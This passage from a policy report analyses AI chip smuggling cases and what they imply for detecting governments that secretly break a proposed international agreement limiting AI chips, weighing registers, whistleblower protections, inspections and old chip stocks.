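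Location checks also have limits that better engineering won't remove. A smuggler can keep chips offline so that they don't reveal where they are. Honest operators also disconnect servers for repairs or security, so someone has to decide which disconnections to investigate. A chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents would pass every check. A new law from Congress also won't make the chips already smuggled into China start reporting their location.

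When a chip stops reporting its location, investigators can trace its serial number to the last recorded buyer and start asking questions within weeks instead of years. The buyer's employees would know this, and the higher risk of detection would make keeping quiet less attractive. Location checks could therefore produce more defectors as well as reduce the need for them. Investigators would still need some, because a missing signal can't identify the broker who arranged the sale.

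## What carries over to an international agreement limiting AI chips

The smugglers in these cases broke a US rule that their customers' government does not accept. Several researchers have proposed agreements under which the United States, China and other countries would all limit their AI chips. Under such an agreement, the main concern would be a government that signed it and secretly smuggled chips anyway.

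### What the proposals would require

The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training any model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times as many to train.

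To enforce the ban, governments would have to know where the chips are. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (two ordinary AI servers) would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and list them in a register, with serial numbers where possible. They would track new chips from the factory onwards, and anyone moving AI chips would have to give the agreement's technical body 14 days' notice and get its approval.

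*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a simple cap on how many chips each country owns would be easier to check than limits on what the chips do, because inspectors would only have to establish that nobody had a large undeclared cluster.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Seven include a register of chip locations and five include protection for whistleblowers, but only two include measures to detect illegal chip trading. That is surprisingly few, since a register is only useful if most of the chips are in it. Some proposers may expect tracking from the factory to make smuggling impossible, but it would do nothing about chips that have already been smuggled. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are between 100,000 and a million smuggled H100s in China alone.

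### What the authors expect of informants

Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful to foreign inspectors for finding hidden clusters of any size above the 16-chip limit. They argue that governments would probably sign such an agreement only if fear of AI were widespread, so some people working on a secret project would share that fear. This is plausible for an engineer who knows what the chips are training, but much less so for a forwarder who thinks he is shipping ordinary computers.

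Baker and colleagues are more cautious about whistleblowers, because their value depends on the "number and loyalty of accomplices". A government could use a small group that it had vetted and kept under surveillance. They suggest, among other remedies, that all the relevant employees regularly visit an office controlled by foreign inspectors, for the same length of time, so that the government can't tell who has talked.

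The inspectors could also ask each visitor whether the official declarations match what he has seen. A technician might mention installing 3,000 servers in a building registered as holding 1,000, without knowing that this broke any rule. The inspectors would then compare the two numbers themselves, which could overcome the split knowledge that held up the Singapore investigations.

In at least 90 percent of the cases in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they exposed, and in at least 87 percent they seemed to have partly moral reasons. Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation. These whistleblowers are more like the staff of a hidden data centre than like a broker in Shenzhen. The cases probably leave out many informants who stayed anonymous, since researchers would have trouble finding them.

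### An example: 100,000 undeclared GPUs

Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). If a government wanted 100,000 undeclared GPUs and had to buy them all abroad after the agreement began, it would need 12,500 servers with eight GPUs each.

The Tampa network allegedly delivered 400 GPUs, the equivalent of 50 servers, so the government would need 250 deliveries of that size. Company-1, the Southeast Asian buyer in the Super Micro case, bought far more. If it spent all of its $2.5 billion on eight-GPU servers, it could have bought about 8,900 at $281,000 each or 4,500 at $550,000.

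The lower price comes from Kovar's report on the Earthmade indictment, in which 27 servers cost about $7.6 million. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on tracking chips, notes that some of Earthmade's servers contained consumer RTX 4090 and 5090 chips, so the 27 may not have been typical. But two other figures support the price. Scher and colleagues put 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or $250,000 for eight, and Tommy Shad English's purchase order in the Thailand case works out at $266,000 a server.

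The higher price is harder to defend because it is 财经杂志's estimate for a B300 server in October 2026. BIS stopped Company-1's supply in August 2025, when few B300 servers can have reached customers. Company-1 did buy some servers with B200s, which cost more than H100s, but it probably bought closer to 8,900 servers than 4,500.

The government's 12,500 servers would cost between $3.5 billion and $6.9 billion, or 1.4 to 2.8 times what Company-1 spent. The table shows how many networks the government would need if each moved as many servers as a known case.

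| Model for each network | Servers moved by each | Networks needed | Knowing parties, without the buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-1, if everything it bought reached China | 4,500 to 8,900 | 2 to 3 | 14 to 21 |
| Company-1, counting only the $510 million that prosecutors say reached China | 930 to 1,800 | 7 to 14 | 49 to 98 |
| Earthmade | About 1,070 | 12 | 36 |
| Tampa | 50 | 250 | 2,000 |

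Each network needs at least one front company, so the number of networks is also the minimum number of front companies. The last column assumes seven knowing parties per network for Company-1, three for Earthmade and eight for Tampa, as in the earlier counts. It excludes buyers in China, because the government would replace them, and assumes that no one works for two networks.

A government with billions to spend would presumably choose large front companies, so the most useful range is 2 to 14 front companies and about 14 to 100 knowing parties. If it had to use small resellers, it could ask each one for repeat deliveries. Ten deliveries per network would reduce the Tampa figures to 25 networks and 200 knowing parties. Buying faster would require more companies and people, since Company-1 took about two years to buy its servers.

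If each person who knew of the scheme had a 1 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be about 13 percent with 14 people and 63 percent with 98. A government that could frighten all of them at once would lower both figures.

A violation could also involve far fewer chips. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 100,000 H100s would reach the training limit they propose in less than three hours, but 1,000 would reach it in 12 days. Those 1,000 chips would fill 125 servers, fewer than the 130 that the Keelung defendants allegedly ordered. A model trained just past the limit might not be dangerous, but one network with about ten knowing parties could supply enough chips to break the rule.

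### What would be different

#### The buyer's government would run the concealment

A government that smuggles chips gives orders to its own customs officers, banks and police, whom commercial smugglers have to get past. It could issue real import papers and name a state laboratory as the user. It could also treat anyone who talked as a spy, and put pressure on the relatives of informants who were abroad. Scher and colleagues think that sting operations, in which police pose as dealers, probably won't work against a state-run violation.

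But more people would also know about a state project. Baker and colleagues list officials, construction and maintenance workers, procurement staff and suppliers among those who would know something about an undeclared data centre. Many engineers would also know, because they would use the chips. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff. That is several times the number of smugglers in most of the estimates above, though a project may need fewer engineers if AI systems can do the engineering.

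#### Several governments would enforce the rule

Singapore had to charge the Aperia officers with fraud because it doesn't enforce American export rules. Under the draft agreement, moving servers from Singapore to Malaysia without approval would break a rule both countries had accepted, and either could investigate without waiting for a request from Washington. A clerk at a freight forwarder could report the shipment to the local authorities.

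However, the draft would let the United States or China block an inspection of its own territory, which is a serious weakness. A "challenge inspection" of a suspected site needs the consent of every member of the executive council, and at first those two countries would be the only members. A refusal would look suspicious, but it would also give the refusing government time to move the chips.

#### An informant would need protection in several countries

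A broker in Kuala Lumpur who helped a government violate the agreement might face charges in both Malaysia and the United States, as well as revenge from that government. Immunity from one country would not protect him from prosecution by the other or from revenge.

In the nuclear trade, a member of a smuggling network who said he had informed on it was still prosecuted. The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan supplied Libya's weapons programme through a network of commercial firms. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer in the network, later said he had tipped off American intelligence about a shipment of centrifuge parts, which officials seized in October 2003. German police arrested him the following year. He spent about four years in custody, mostly in Switzerland, and a Swiss court convicted him in 2012.

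The draft would require all members to protect informants and offer them and their families asylum. It would forbid governments from prosecuting informants in retaliation, but doesn't clearly promise immunity to someone who confesses to smuggling. Scher and colleagues mention rewards only as an option, because governments might see a reward as paying citizens to betray their own country.

Another clause could put informants in danger. It would require the technical body to pass everything it received to both the United States and China. The body would also have to keep informants' identities secret unless disclosure was strictly necessary, but a report on a secret Chinese site could contain details that only six people knew, and those details could identify the informant. An informant might be safer reporting directly to the rival government.

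#### Old stocks would need no smuggling

A government could buy chips before the agreement began and then not declare them. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban may stockpile chips and may refuse to let anyone track the ones at military sites. Purchases made before the agreement might have been legal, in which case the sellers would have no crime to confess.

Smugglers may already have brought enough chips into China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that by the end of 2025 they had brought in more than six times the computing power of 100,000 H100s. The Chinese government would still have to collect the chips from the companies that own them, or let those companies leave them off the register. Either would create witnesses, though most of them would live in China.

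### The case that today's networks are a good guide

A government that needed foreign chips after the agreement began would have to get them from the same few manufacturers as smugglers do today, in the same heavy servers and through the same ports. Its officials couldn't place the order themselves, so it would need a front company with a believable use for the servers. The company's officers and brokers would work mainly for money, as such people do now, and the government would have limited power over those who lived abroad. Libya also relied on commercial suppliers with their own interests.

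Stricter rules would probably also force smugglers to involve more people, as seems to have happened in Keelung, and a worldwide register would add another set of checks. Payments would be hard to hide too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that intelligence agencies look for purchases of chips and data-centre parts, and estimates that they could be ready within a year. A few front companies spending several billion dollars between them would leave the agencies plenty of evidence to find.

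### The case that they are not

A determined government could avoid almost every step at which commercial smugglers have been exposed. If it used chips from old stocks or its own factories, it would not need a front company, a false end-user statement or a foreign forwarder. The cases in this report would then be no guide to its chances of avoiding detection, because they all involve getting chips across a border.

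A government secretly breaking the agreement could also choose its participants more carefully than commercial smugglers, who recruit whoever is available and cheap, such as warehouse workers they barely know. It could pick people with security clearances, keep watching them, and tell them that the project is vital to national defence. Even without these advantages, commercial smugglers have had no proven defections.

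Finding the chips by other means would be difficult but not hopeless. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably spot an unconcealed data centre of about 10,000 H100s, which draws some 10 megawatts. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container and wouldn't stand out from outside. They think even a government would find it difficult to hide 100,000 H100s, but they can't rule it out.

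How well the evidence on smuggling carries over depends mainly on where the violator gets its chips. A country with few chips and no advanced chip factories would have to smuggle them in, and the networks described here are probably the best available guide to how it would do so. They are a poor guide to how China or the United States would break an agreement, since either could instead under-report what it has.

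### Who stays outside the state's control

The table assumes that the violating state is neither the United States nor the home of the main chip factories.

| Participant | Outside the state's control? | Needed if the chips are old stock? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designers and factories | Yes | No, but they have production and sales records |
| Server makers' sales and compliance staff | Yes, unless the state has recruited them | No, but they have serial numbers |
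| Front-company officers and brokers abroad | Partly; they may have money or relatives in the state | No |
| Forwarders, carriers and banks in other countries | Mostly | No |
| Foreign suppliers of power and cooling equipment | Yes | Only if the state builds a new site |
| Data-centre staff, engineers and officials | No, unless they leave the country | Yes |

With old stocks, nearly everyone the state still needs is within its reach. The manufacturers' records are the main evidence outside it. Scher and colleagues argue that even a classified project will probably have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips can be traced to the company that owns them. They think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is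 still ten times as many as the government in the example wants.

If the United States were the violator, Nvidia and several of the largest server makers would be under its control. Chinese inspectors would then depend on records from factories in Taiwan and South Korea, which show how many chips the factories made but not necessarily who ended up with them.
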